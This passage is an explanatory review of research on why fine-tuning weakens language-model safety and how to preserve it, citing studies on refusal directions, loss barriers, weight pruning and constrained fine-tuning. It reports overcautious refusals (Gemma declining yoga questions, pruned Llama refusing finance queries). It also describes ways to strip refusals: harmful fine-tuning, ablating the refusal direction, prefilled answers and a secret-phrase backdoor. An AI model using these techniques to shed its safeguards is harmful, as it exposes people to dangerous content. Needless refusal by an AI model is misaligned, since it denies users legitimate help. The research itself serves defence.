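If harmless learning needed the directions that damage safety, blocking them would also block the learning. Yang and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

Here C⊥ΔW is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, for each of four tasks:

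| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, with penalty | Task score, ordinary | Task score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 48.0% | 6.0% | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| Sorting news by topic | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| School mathematics | 56.0% | 14.4% | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4% | 3.2% | 49.8 | 58.9 |

The models learned the useful part of the data about as well as before, or better, and much less of the harmful part. So training can be selective in a way the identity claim rules out, at least when the person doing the training wants the model to stay safe.

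The penalty may work for a different reason than the one Yang and colleagues give. If the alignment direction is a single line through a space with billions of dimensions, then all the dimensions but one are at right angles to it, and the penalty discourages nearly any movement of the weights. That would also explain why penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did nothing for safety, since such a penalty leaves the weights free to move in almost every direction. Lisa, a rival method that also limits how far the model drifts, worked less well. On the news task, with harmful data making up between none and a fifth of the examples, it left an average of 14.5% harmful answers, against 4.1% for AsFT. Limiting distance may therefore not fully explain AsFT's results, but the two methods differ in other ways. Accuracy did begin to fall when λ exceeded 10, so learning needs some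 of the movement that the penalty discourages. On either explanation, these tasks needed less of that movement than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Bach and colleagues came at the question from the other end. They let fine-tuning do its damage and then looked for a nearby model that was safe and still good at the task. Their method changes the weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L(harmful)

where H is the Hessian of the task's loss. The gradient points towards a higher loss on harmful content. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step wherever the task's loss is sharply curved. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same gradient gives a step a hundred times longer in the flatter one. Calculating the full Hessian would be impractical, so they approximated it for the LoRA weights alone. Three rounds took under half an hour on one processor.

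This repair cut harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% for a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on Dolly, from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen 2.5, and from 21.4% to zero for Llama-2. It raised the loss on the fine-tuning task slightly, undoing at most about a seventh of each model's improvement. On five of six tests, the repaired Llama-2 also gained at least as much from five examples in the prompt as the unrepaired model did, so the repair had not made it generally worse at learning that way. Since a safe model that does the task well exists so close to the damaged one, the task did not require most of the damage.

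The repaired safety was still shallow. When an answer began with four words of compliance, the repaired Llama-3.1 model produced harmful content 63.0% of the time, which was better than the 78.4% for ordinary LoRA but worse than the 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning. The repaired Qwen's VISAGE score was 56, compared with 21 after ordinary LoRA, but that score measures resistance to random changes, which an attacker has no reason to make.

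Keeping to flatter regions during fine-tuning helps less consistently. Guo and colleagues used a form of sharpness-aware minimization while training Qwen on 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful answers fell from 63.6% to 32.7%, and the model kept more of its general knowledge. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 60.3%, slightly worse than the 57.9% for ordinary training. Choosing harmless examples by their gradients had helped somewhat in Guo's other tests, but a second selection method made one result worse. The model with the most safety training gave 70.6% harmful answers after training on the supposedly safer examples, compared with 63.4% after training on random ones. A slow drift that no single gradient reveals would explain this, but so would a poor selection method.

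On this evidence, training on harmless tasks mostly drifts into the directions that damage safety without needing them. The two properties are still related, because gradient descent follows the slope of the new task's loss, and nothing in that slope keeps the model inside the safety basin. An honest developer can add a penalty during training to keep it there, or repair the model afterwards. Someone who wants harmful answers will do neither, and by Yang's measurements the edge of the basin is very close in the direction they want to go. To protect a published model from them, developers would have to move that edge further away, or make the route to it harder to find, before releasing the weights.

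## Paths between safe and unsafe models

A published model's safety would be harder to remove if safe and unsafe models lay in separate valleys of the loss landscape, with high ground between them. Researchers look for high ground between two models by blending their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B, the blend is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the model along the straight line from A to B, and testing the blends along the way gives the loss at each point.

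### The loss barrier

Two trained models are mode connected if some path between them, straight or curved, keeps the loss low all the way. They are linearly mode connected if the straight line does. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) credits to a 2020 paper by Frankle and colleagues. For two models with about the same loss L, it is

barrier = max L(θ(λ)) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

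where the maximum is over all values of λ from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is (x² + y² − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The models (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have zero loss, but the straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. A path around the circle avoids this barrier, so the two models are mode connected, but not linearly. The barrier is smaller between zero-loss models that are closer together. Between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, it is only 0.01, which is the loss at the midpoint (0.9, 0.3).

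In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found that low-loss paths often join networks trained from different random starting weights, as Qin, Qian et al. (2022) recount in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. The paths were usually curved, and finding them took extra training. Frankle et al. then showed that a straight low-loss path can join two networks that start from the same weights and see the training data in different orders.

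### Why fine-tuned models share a basin

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model share a long training history and usually stay close to that model. If the loss is bowl-shaped over the region they reach, blending the weights of two models cannot give a higher loss than the weighted average of their losses, so there is no barrier between them. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) generally found no drop in performance along the straight path between two image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. They concluded that pre-training guides later training into a flat basin.

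Qin and colleagues found the same for T5, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned two copies on the same task and tested 24 evenly spaced blends of the two. Performance held up across the blends, even when the copies had learned from separate halves of the dataset. When the copies had learned from different datasets for the same kind of task, performance on one dataset fell almost steadily from one copy to the other while performance on the other dataset rose, with no dip in the middle.

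The training method made a difference. Two adapters (small add-ons like LoRA's) with different random starting values did have a barrier between them. Qin and colleagues avoided it by following a curve that bends towards a third set of weights, which they trained to keep the loss low along it. Models that had learned different tasks were not connected, but more pre-training brought their low-loss regions closer together. This fits the common-cause claim, since pre-training seems to put many useful models close to one starting point.

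Some barriers are due only to how a network stores what it has learned. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, and rearranging their connections to match, changes the weights but not the outputs. But a blend of the original and the renumbered copy would mix unrelated neurons and might work badly. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) corrected for renumbering and for other changes that leave the outputs alone, such as rotating the internal activity of a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. After these corrections, it found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. Customers and attackers rarely need such corrections, because both start from the published weights.

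### Models that work in different ways

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether low-loss paths also join such models. They call a model invariant to a change in its input, such as a different background in a photograph, if the change does not raise the model's loss. They say two models have similar mechanisms if they are invariant to the same changes.

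The researchers added a small box to photographs from ten classes, such as planes and cats, and placed it so that its position indicated the correct class. Models trained on these images relied on the box, while models trained on the plain images relied on the picture itself. Because of this difference in mechanism, loss rose along the straight line between the two kinds of model, even after the researchers had matched up the neurons. Fairly simple curved paths of low loss did connect them, and the paper argues that a large enough network always has some continuous low-loss path.

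Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as renumbered neurons. Models with different mechanisms may still be joined by such a path, and the paper suggests that this can happen when the mechanisms are about equally complex.

They also tested whether fine-tuning could stop a model from relying on the box. In one experiment, they pre-trained a model on images of which 60% had a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the paper's method, which puts a barrier between the old model and the new one and trains the new one to treat images with and without boxes alike.

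| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right place for the picture | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Picture swapped, box still marking the original class | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did well on images without the box but still followed the box when it was present. The new method almost eliminated this reliance, though it removed less of it on a harder dataset with 100 classes. High learning rates could also change the mechanism, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such rates are likely to damage what the model learned in pre-training, so that fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch.

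### If safety had its own mechanism

These experiments used image classifiers and did not study safety, but they suggest what a sturdier safeguard might look like. For example, a chatbot might answer chemistry questions using a mechanism that works only for harmless ones. An attacker would have to replace that mechanism, which could possibly require a lot of data and make the model much less capable, while a customer who wanted a chemistry tutor could keep it. Safety would then be hard to remove from a model that was still easy to customize.

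Refusals in current models do not seem to work like this. Reliance on the box survived fine-tuning on images without boxes, whereas refusals weaken even when the fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests. Refusals are therefore closer to the thin wrapper that Jain, Kirk and colleagues described in 2023 than to a deeply rooted mechanism.

A deeper mechanism might not stop an attacker either. Training on the box-free images did not penalize the model for using boxes, but harmful fine-tuning penalizes refusal in every example. With the new method, 2,500 images can also be enough to change a mechanism deliberately.

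### Measuring the barrier directly

Researchers do not appear to have measured the loss barrier between a safe chatbot and its un-aligned version in any published work. The nearest result is in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which used small models trained on an artificial language. Safety training taught these models to answer unsafe combinations of instruction and text with a single blank token. The researchers trained models with three safety methods and blended the models' weights in pairs. Moving from a weaker method to a stronger one gradually lowered the success rate of jailbreaks, while accuracy on safe inputs held up. They concluded that all the safety-trained models lay in one basin.

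They also moved from the model before safety training towards the safe model, and then up to 50% beyond it. With the weakest method, going beyond the safe model increased resistance to jailbreaks and only slightly worsened performance on safe inputs. On the line from the base Llama-2 to its chat version, the gap between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe requests grew steadily. This gap measures activity rather than loss, and the chat version had learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) likewise reports that Llama-3's internal safety directions change smoothly between the original and a fine-tuned model, but it does not report a barrier.

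The usual formula for a barrier assumes that both models have about the same loss, so using it here would need some care. Suppose the loss on refusals is 0.1 for the safe model and 2.1 for the un-aligned one, and rises evenly between them. The formula subtracts the average of the two losses from the highest loss on the path, which gives a barrier of 2.1 − 1.1 = 1 even though the path has no hump. Theus and colleagues instead compare each blend's loss with the average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the blend, which gives zero.

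The most useful test would measure two losses along the line from the safe model to the un-aligned one, one on ordinary text and one on harmful answers. If the first stayed flat and the second fell steadily, the two models would share a basin, and an attacker could keep reducing the loss on harmful answers without losing general ability. If Lubana's conjecture holds for language models, a loss barrier that remained after correcting for symmetries would suggest that the two models work in different ways. Repeating the test on a model built to resist tampering could show whether the defence had moved the model to another basin or only made the route harder to find. Even a high barrier would not prove the model secure, since training can follow a curved path around it.

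### Restoring safety by arithmetic

Blending and adding weights would often fail if high barriers lay between safe and fine-tuned models, so the success of these methods is indirect evidence that the barriers are low. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) subtracted the weights of an unaligned Llama-2 from those of the safe one and called the difference a safety vector. They then added half of this vector to copies of Llama-2 that had lost some of their safety while learning Chinese, Hindi, English instructions, programming or mathematics.

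Averaged over three sets of harmful questions, adding the safety vector cut harmful answers from 9.2% to about 1.5% after full fine-tuning. After LoRA, the rate fell from 18.6% to about 6.2%, or to 5.1% when the researchers first discarded a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes and scaled up the rest. Without that extra step, adding the vector lowered task scores by an average of 2.4% after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. For each type of fine-tuning, a single vector worked on all five tasks with no further training, so the safety and task changes seem to interfere little with each other. The repair was weaker in other languages. In Vietnamese, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from LoRA models from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama-2.

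*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) blended each fine-tuned model with the safe model it came from, without using a safety vector. The experiments covered Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on four harmless tasks. As the blend shifted towards the safe model, harmful answers became rarer and task performance changed smoothly. Some blends were nearly as safe as the original and did the task at least as well as the fine-tuned model. This could happen if, moving from the safe model to the fine-tuned one, most of the new skill is gained early and most of the safety is lost late.

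Other researchers have found a much higher price for adding a safety vector. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, compared it with a more selective method. They trained a separate LoRA add-on to be safe and blended it into the fine-tuned model, but only in layers where the fine-tuning change pointed too far away from the direction of alignment. Each cell gives the task score, then the rate of harmful answers:

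| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety vector added | Selective merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical research questions | 55.2, 5.0% | 72.6, 12.5% | 57.1, 5.8% | 72.2, 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1, school mathematics | 73.8, 11.3% | 78.2, 28.3% | 74.2, 11.9% | 78.5, 8.8% |
| Qwen-2, school mathematics | 58.4, 18.2% | 70.1, 25.3% | 60.7, 18.8% | 72.9, 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, school mathematics | 54.6, 14.2% | 77.0, 22.1% | 56.3, 18.3% | 78.4, 10.1% |

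In these tests, adding the safety vector undid most of what the models had learned, while selective merging kept nearly all of that learning and left three of the four models safer than before fine-tuning. Some of that improvement may come from the extra safety examples used to train the add-on. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by direction, Llama-3.1's mathematics score fell to 42.1, and 17.4% of its answers to harmful requests were still harmful.

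A vector that restores safety may also contain changes unrelated to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the weight changes produced by useful, harmful and safety training. Harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair, and the study found no part of the weight space that was specific to safety. This may be why adding a whole vector can damage a new skill. It also makes a filter that blocks only harmful changes harder to build.

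### What a low barrier leaves open

A low barrier between a safe model and its un-aligned version would show that a path with little loss of general ability connects them, but not that useful training follows that path. Take a model with two weights, x and y, that starts at (0, 0) and becomes unsafe as x approaches 1. Suppose its general ability depends on neither weight, so there is no barrier on the way to the un-aligned model at (1, 0). If the loss on a new task is (y − 1)², gradient descent goes straight to (0, 1), and the model learns the task without losing any safety. If the loss is (x + y − 1)², gradient descent goes to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the un-aligned value of x. The barrier is zero in both cases, so a customer cannot use it to predict whether training on a task will damage safety. It also doesn't show how hard it is for an attacker who has only the safe model to find the path.

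Merging, like the training penalty that Yang and colleagues used, counts against the claim that shallow safety and easy customizability are one property only when the person using it wants the model to stay safe. Farn and colleagues used only harmless training data, and Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired damage that harmless fine-tuning had already done. Neither study tested whether the repaired safety would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

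## Whether safety and new skills use the same internal parts

If a model's safety training is easy to undo because the model is easy to adapt, then learning a harmless task and losing safety should change the same parts of the model. Comparing weight changes only partly tests this, because one weight can affect many behaviours. Researchers have therefore also studied the activations those weights produce as the model processes a request and begins to answer.

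### Reading a model's activity

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activity. The list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. To find the direction in that space that corresponds to harmfulness, researchers give the model many harmful and harmless requests, average the activity for each group, and subtract:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

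If the activity consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), then r would be (2, 0), and only the first number would carry information about harm.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. It multiplies each number in the activity by a fitted weight, adds up the results, and labels the request harmful if the total exceeds a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about harmfulness in a simple form, but the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

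### Refusal as a direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They found one direction in each model's internal activations by comparing its responses to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

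The change had little effect on the models' other abilities, so refusal is separable at least in the sense that someone can remove it largely on its own. That doesn't show whether learning a new skill would disturb refusal.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which whole families of directions could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of requests that models decline, including requests that are dangerous, lack information or ask for things a chatbot cannot do. In a Gemma model, the directions for these sets were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected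 how the model refused.

Removing the safety direction largely ended safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core, and that each kind also has its own features. A single direction therefore poorly describes how the model produces refusal, although it is a good description of how to control it.

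### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the model's activity at the last token of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the formatting markers between the request and the answer, it clustered by whether the model would refuse.

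To test the difference, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests.

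In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues looked for the same pattern after harmless fine-tuning. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using LoRA for 120 and full fine-tuning for 18. The training data came from Alpaca, Dolly, a collection of programming instructions, school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

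The researchers trained probes on the original models, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how well a probe separated 288 new requests of each kind:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

The table gives the median separation after fine-tuning as a share of the separation before it, so 1 means no change.

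| Probe | Position | Versions that kept refusing | Versions with weaker refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, original probe | End of request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harmfulness, original probe | Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Harmfulness, retrained probe | Just before the answer | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Length of request, original probe | Just before the answer | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the original probe worked as well as before, even in a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In every version, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. In versions with weaker refusal, the gap between the average scores shrank to about 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a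 factor of 1.3, so the gap relative to the spread fell to about 0.4 of its original value.

The drift closely tracked the loss of refusals. For each of the eight models, every version with weaker refusal retained less separation than every version that kept refusing. The requests that a model complied with also drifted further than the ones it still refused. The probe for request length lost accuracy at this position too, so fine-tuning disturbs the position generally, but that loss of accuracy tracked refusal much less closely.

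Qi, Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2023, as one explanation, that harmless fine-tuning makes a model forget. These results count against that explanation, at least if it means forgetting which requests are harmful. They fit the later finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, since the probe fails at the position where the model computes the first token. They also support Guo and colleagues' account, in which the connection between recognizing harm and refusing is broken. Guo's team found the sharpest change in curvature in the last layer, but in five of Cao and colleagues' eight models the drift was already visible halfway through the layers.

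The probes may have relied partly on style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The contrast was smaller but still clear on requests from other sources, where versions with weaker refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Cao and colleagues also did not test whether altering the activity restored refusals, so the drift may accompany the loss of refusals without causing it.

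Harmful fine-tuning may change the model more deeply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning rotated harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4 degrees, and that the paper's defence reduced this to 20.4 degrees. This need not conflict with Zhao's result. A direction rotated by 54.4 degrees still has a component along the original direction equal to about 58% of its length, which might be enough for a probe trained before the fine-tuning to work.

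If a fine-tuned model still represents harmfulness internally, developers might be able to make refusal depend more strongly on that representation. *HARC* (2026) trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

### Which harmless data do the damage

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the effect on refusal depended heavily on the kind of training data. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of seven of the models, Dolly in 18 of 21 and the programming instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics and medicine mostly changed refusal by no more than a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics. When asked for help robbing a bank, a Llama model gave a plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after the same amount of training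 on mathematics.

Even in the versions that kept refusing, most of them trained on mathematics or medicine, the activity just before the answer shifted by a median of 0.84 times the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Harmless training can therefore greatly change the activity from which a refusal starts without removing the refusal. If those versions also learned their tasks well, then learning a task and losing refusals change the activity in the same place but in different directions, which is hard to reconcile with the identity claim.

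Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose a way to predict how much fine-tuning on a harmless dataset will weaken a model's safety. They argue that the damage is greater when the dataset resembles the model's safety-training data. They measure resemblance by comparing a model's activity at the last token of each example's answer. They also argue that safety training on a narrow range of examples produces refusals that similar data can easily overwrite.

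To test this, they trained Llama-2 base models on the same harmless general conversations plus 5,000 safety examples. Each model's safety examples were either the most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar, or a random selection. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Similar safety data | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
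| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, summarizing conversations | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, summarizing conversations | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Dissimilar safety data gave the best result in every row, and the 7B models learned to summarize about equally well in all three cases. But the effect is small compared with the total damage. More than half of the largest difference, 10.3 points, may also have existed before fine-tuning. At that point, the 13B models with similar safety data gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for those with dissimilar data.

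The pattern also had exceptions. The 7B model trained on only 1,000 safety examples did worse after Alpaca if those examples were random than if they were similar (56.3% against 48.3%). Which harmless dataset did more damage also varied between the models. With all 7,774 safety examples, Alpaca was slightly worse than summarizing for the 7B model (32.3% against 29.7%), but summarizing was much worse for the 13B model (53.3% against 38.0%).

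Similarity therefore seems to predict interference between safety and a new skill, but only weakly. To the extent that it does, the two interfere because their training data produce similar activity in the model, and a developer can reduce the interference by choosing different safety data. This is practical for a company that sees a customer's data before choosing a suitable model to fine-tune. But someone who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot choose safety data that differ from everything people might later teach it.

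### The weights that produce harmful answers

All of this concerns whether a model refuses. Producing the harmful answer is a separate ability, and Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind it. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers:

score = weight × gradient

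Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this score. If the score is −0.02, removing the weight raises the loss on harmful answers by about 0.02, so the weight was helping to produce them. The researchers pruned (set to zero) the weights with the most negative scores, except any that were also important for answering ordinary Alpaca instructions.

The researchers removed only about 0.0005% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models produced far less harmful content, even when the researchers disabled the models' refusals and wrote the start of the answers for them. Pruning based on one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech and instructions for physical violence. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

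This does not work for every ability. When the researchers pruned factual knowledge in the same way, harmful answers declined too. The dependence is mostly one-way, since harmful answers require facts but most facts are unrelated to harm.

Safety training seems to increase the separation. Pruning cut harmful output by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 47.5% in its base model, with a loss of at most 5 points on a trivia test in each case. In versions of OLMo-3-7B with their refusals disabled, pruning cut harmful output by 38.5% after training on example answers and by 94.1% after further training on preferences, this time with a loss of at most 10 points. But pruning cut harmful output by 93.5% even in Qwen's 14-billion-weight base model, perhaps because its pre-training text included refusals. If safety training does cause the separation, it changes more than the model's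 opening words, even though the refusals remain easy to remove.

Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, then scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless or refused) to 1 (fully harmful and useful). In a separate test before any fine-tuning, they asked harmless questions about personal finance.

| Model | Harmfulness after Dolly, unpruned | Harmfulness after Dolly, pruned | Reduction | Finance questions refused, unpruned → pruned |
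|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% | 0% → 0.5% |

Llama, the model with the largest reduction in harmfulness, also became unwilling to answer finance questions. Pruning made it refuse more in general, and the Dolly test didn't bypass refusals, so some of the 88% reduction may reflect extra caution rather than a lost ability to produce harm. The pruned Qwen models still answered nearly all the finance questions, but the 14B model apologized first 73.0% of the time and the 32B model 45.9%. The protection was weakest in the largest model, although Orgad and colleagues found elsewhere that harmful output is easier to separate in larger Qwen models.

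Other abilities declined less. Accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the 14B Qwen, and average scores on reasoning tests fell by 4 to 5 points. Both models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. When the researchers wrote the start of the explanations, the models could still give reasonable ones, though average quality dropped from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. Llama also wrongly labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

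The pruned models were not tamper-resistant. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of their ability to produce harmful answers, although some of the new answers looked like harmful advice but contained nothing usable. The models still had the knowledge, and training could create another way to reach it, much as fine-tuning bypassed the weights that Wei and colleagues froze in 2024.

A related experiment tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Pruning a different set of weights from those for harmful answers before this training reduced the misbehaviour, and the models still learned the narrow task. Pruning the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect, so the "unified mechanism" in the paper's title does not cover every way a model can go wrong.

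### Shared directions, separate weights

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* is the main evidence that safety and new skills share internal parts. The researchers identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most in five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 unsafe answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in those directions. This part improved mathematics more than an equally large random part of the change, and it also made harmful training more effective.

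Next, the researchers trained models on four-fifths mathematics and one-fifth harmful answers, and removed the same directions from the result. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions improved safety about as much and hurt mathematics less. The directions that matter most for alignment seem to be ones along which any training has a large effect, as the common-cause claim predicts.

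The pruning results are compatible with this because the two studies divide the model in different ways. A main direction of change in a matrix usually involves nearly all of the matrix's weights, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed about one weight in 200,000. A small set of weights can be essential for harmful answers without standing out in any main direction.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activity, while Cao and colleagues could tell the two apart almost perfectly using probes. These findings can both be true if, for example, the activity for each group varies widely along the same hundred directions, but the groups differ slightly and reliably along one more. Comparing the main directions would then show a large overlap, while a probe would detect the extra direction that separates the groups.

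Safety and new skills share the directions along which training is most effective and the point at which an answer begins. The overlap is partial, because the model's internal signal that a request is harmful survives training on harmless data, and some training greatly changes the model's internal activity before the answer without weakening refusal. This overlap explains why training often damages safety, but it does not make the damage inevitable.

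None of these experiments measured whether separating the parts makes a model harder to teach. The Dolly test reported how harmful the pruned models became but not how much they learned.

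## Customizing a model while keeping its safety

An honest customer wants a model that does a new job and still refuses harmful requests. A company that sells fine-tuning wants the same, even if some customers don't, and it controls the training. If learning a harmless task and losing safety were the same change, any method that prevented the loss would also hold back the learning, and scores on the new task would fall.

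Careful training alone can prevent some of the damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue that when harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe, the cause is often "poor optimization choices, rather than inherent trade-offs." They reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 16% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Data that contain harmful examples require stronger measures.

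### Holding the first tokens in place

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that makes those tokens the hardest to change. Ordinary fine-tuning adds up −log p over the tokens of each example answer, where p is the probability the model currently gives the token. The new loss also uses q, the probability the original safe model gives it. For the token at position t, it is

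loss = (2/βₜ) × log(1 + (q/p)^βₜ)

The number βₜ sets how strong the constraint is at that position. In training, the new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

2 / (1 + (p/q)^βₜ)

At the start p equals q, so this factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The factor shrinks as the model makes the token more probable than the safe model did. If a token has become ten times as probable and β is 2, the factor is 2/101, or about 0.02, and training barely raises that token's probability any further. If β is 0.1, the factor for the same increase is still 0.89.

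Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint does nothing until p and q differ, and a few large early steps could break the refusals before it takes hold. Each cell shows the result of ordinary fine-tuning, then of constrained fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, harmfulness rate | Llama-2, task score | Gemma, harmfulness rate | Gemma, task score |
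|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | – | 81.6% → 1.9% | – |
| 100 obedience examples | 79.5% → 8.1% | – | 83.6% → 9.1% | – |
| Summarizing conversations | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 | 2.0% → 2.4% | 51.5 → 51.9 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 | 2.8% → 2.4% | 99.2 → 98.6 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 | 2.9% → 1.7% | 63.3 → 63.6 |

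The only large loss was in Llama's mathematics score, where the constraint removed about a quarter of the usual gain over the 25.5 the model scored before fine-tuning. The constraint added little protection for an honest user, because the gradual learning rate alone protected Llama about as well on all three harmless tasks without lowering its scores. On the harmful examples, the gradual rate alone had no effect and the constraint alone left a harmfulness rate of 29.1%, so reaching 4.6% required both.

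The constraint also helped against a hidden attack that a provider's tests could miss. Qi and colleagues trained Llama to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. With ordinary fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate was 7.6% without the phrase and 90.9% with it. The constraint cut the rate with the phrase to 10.9%.

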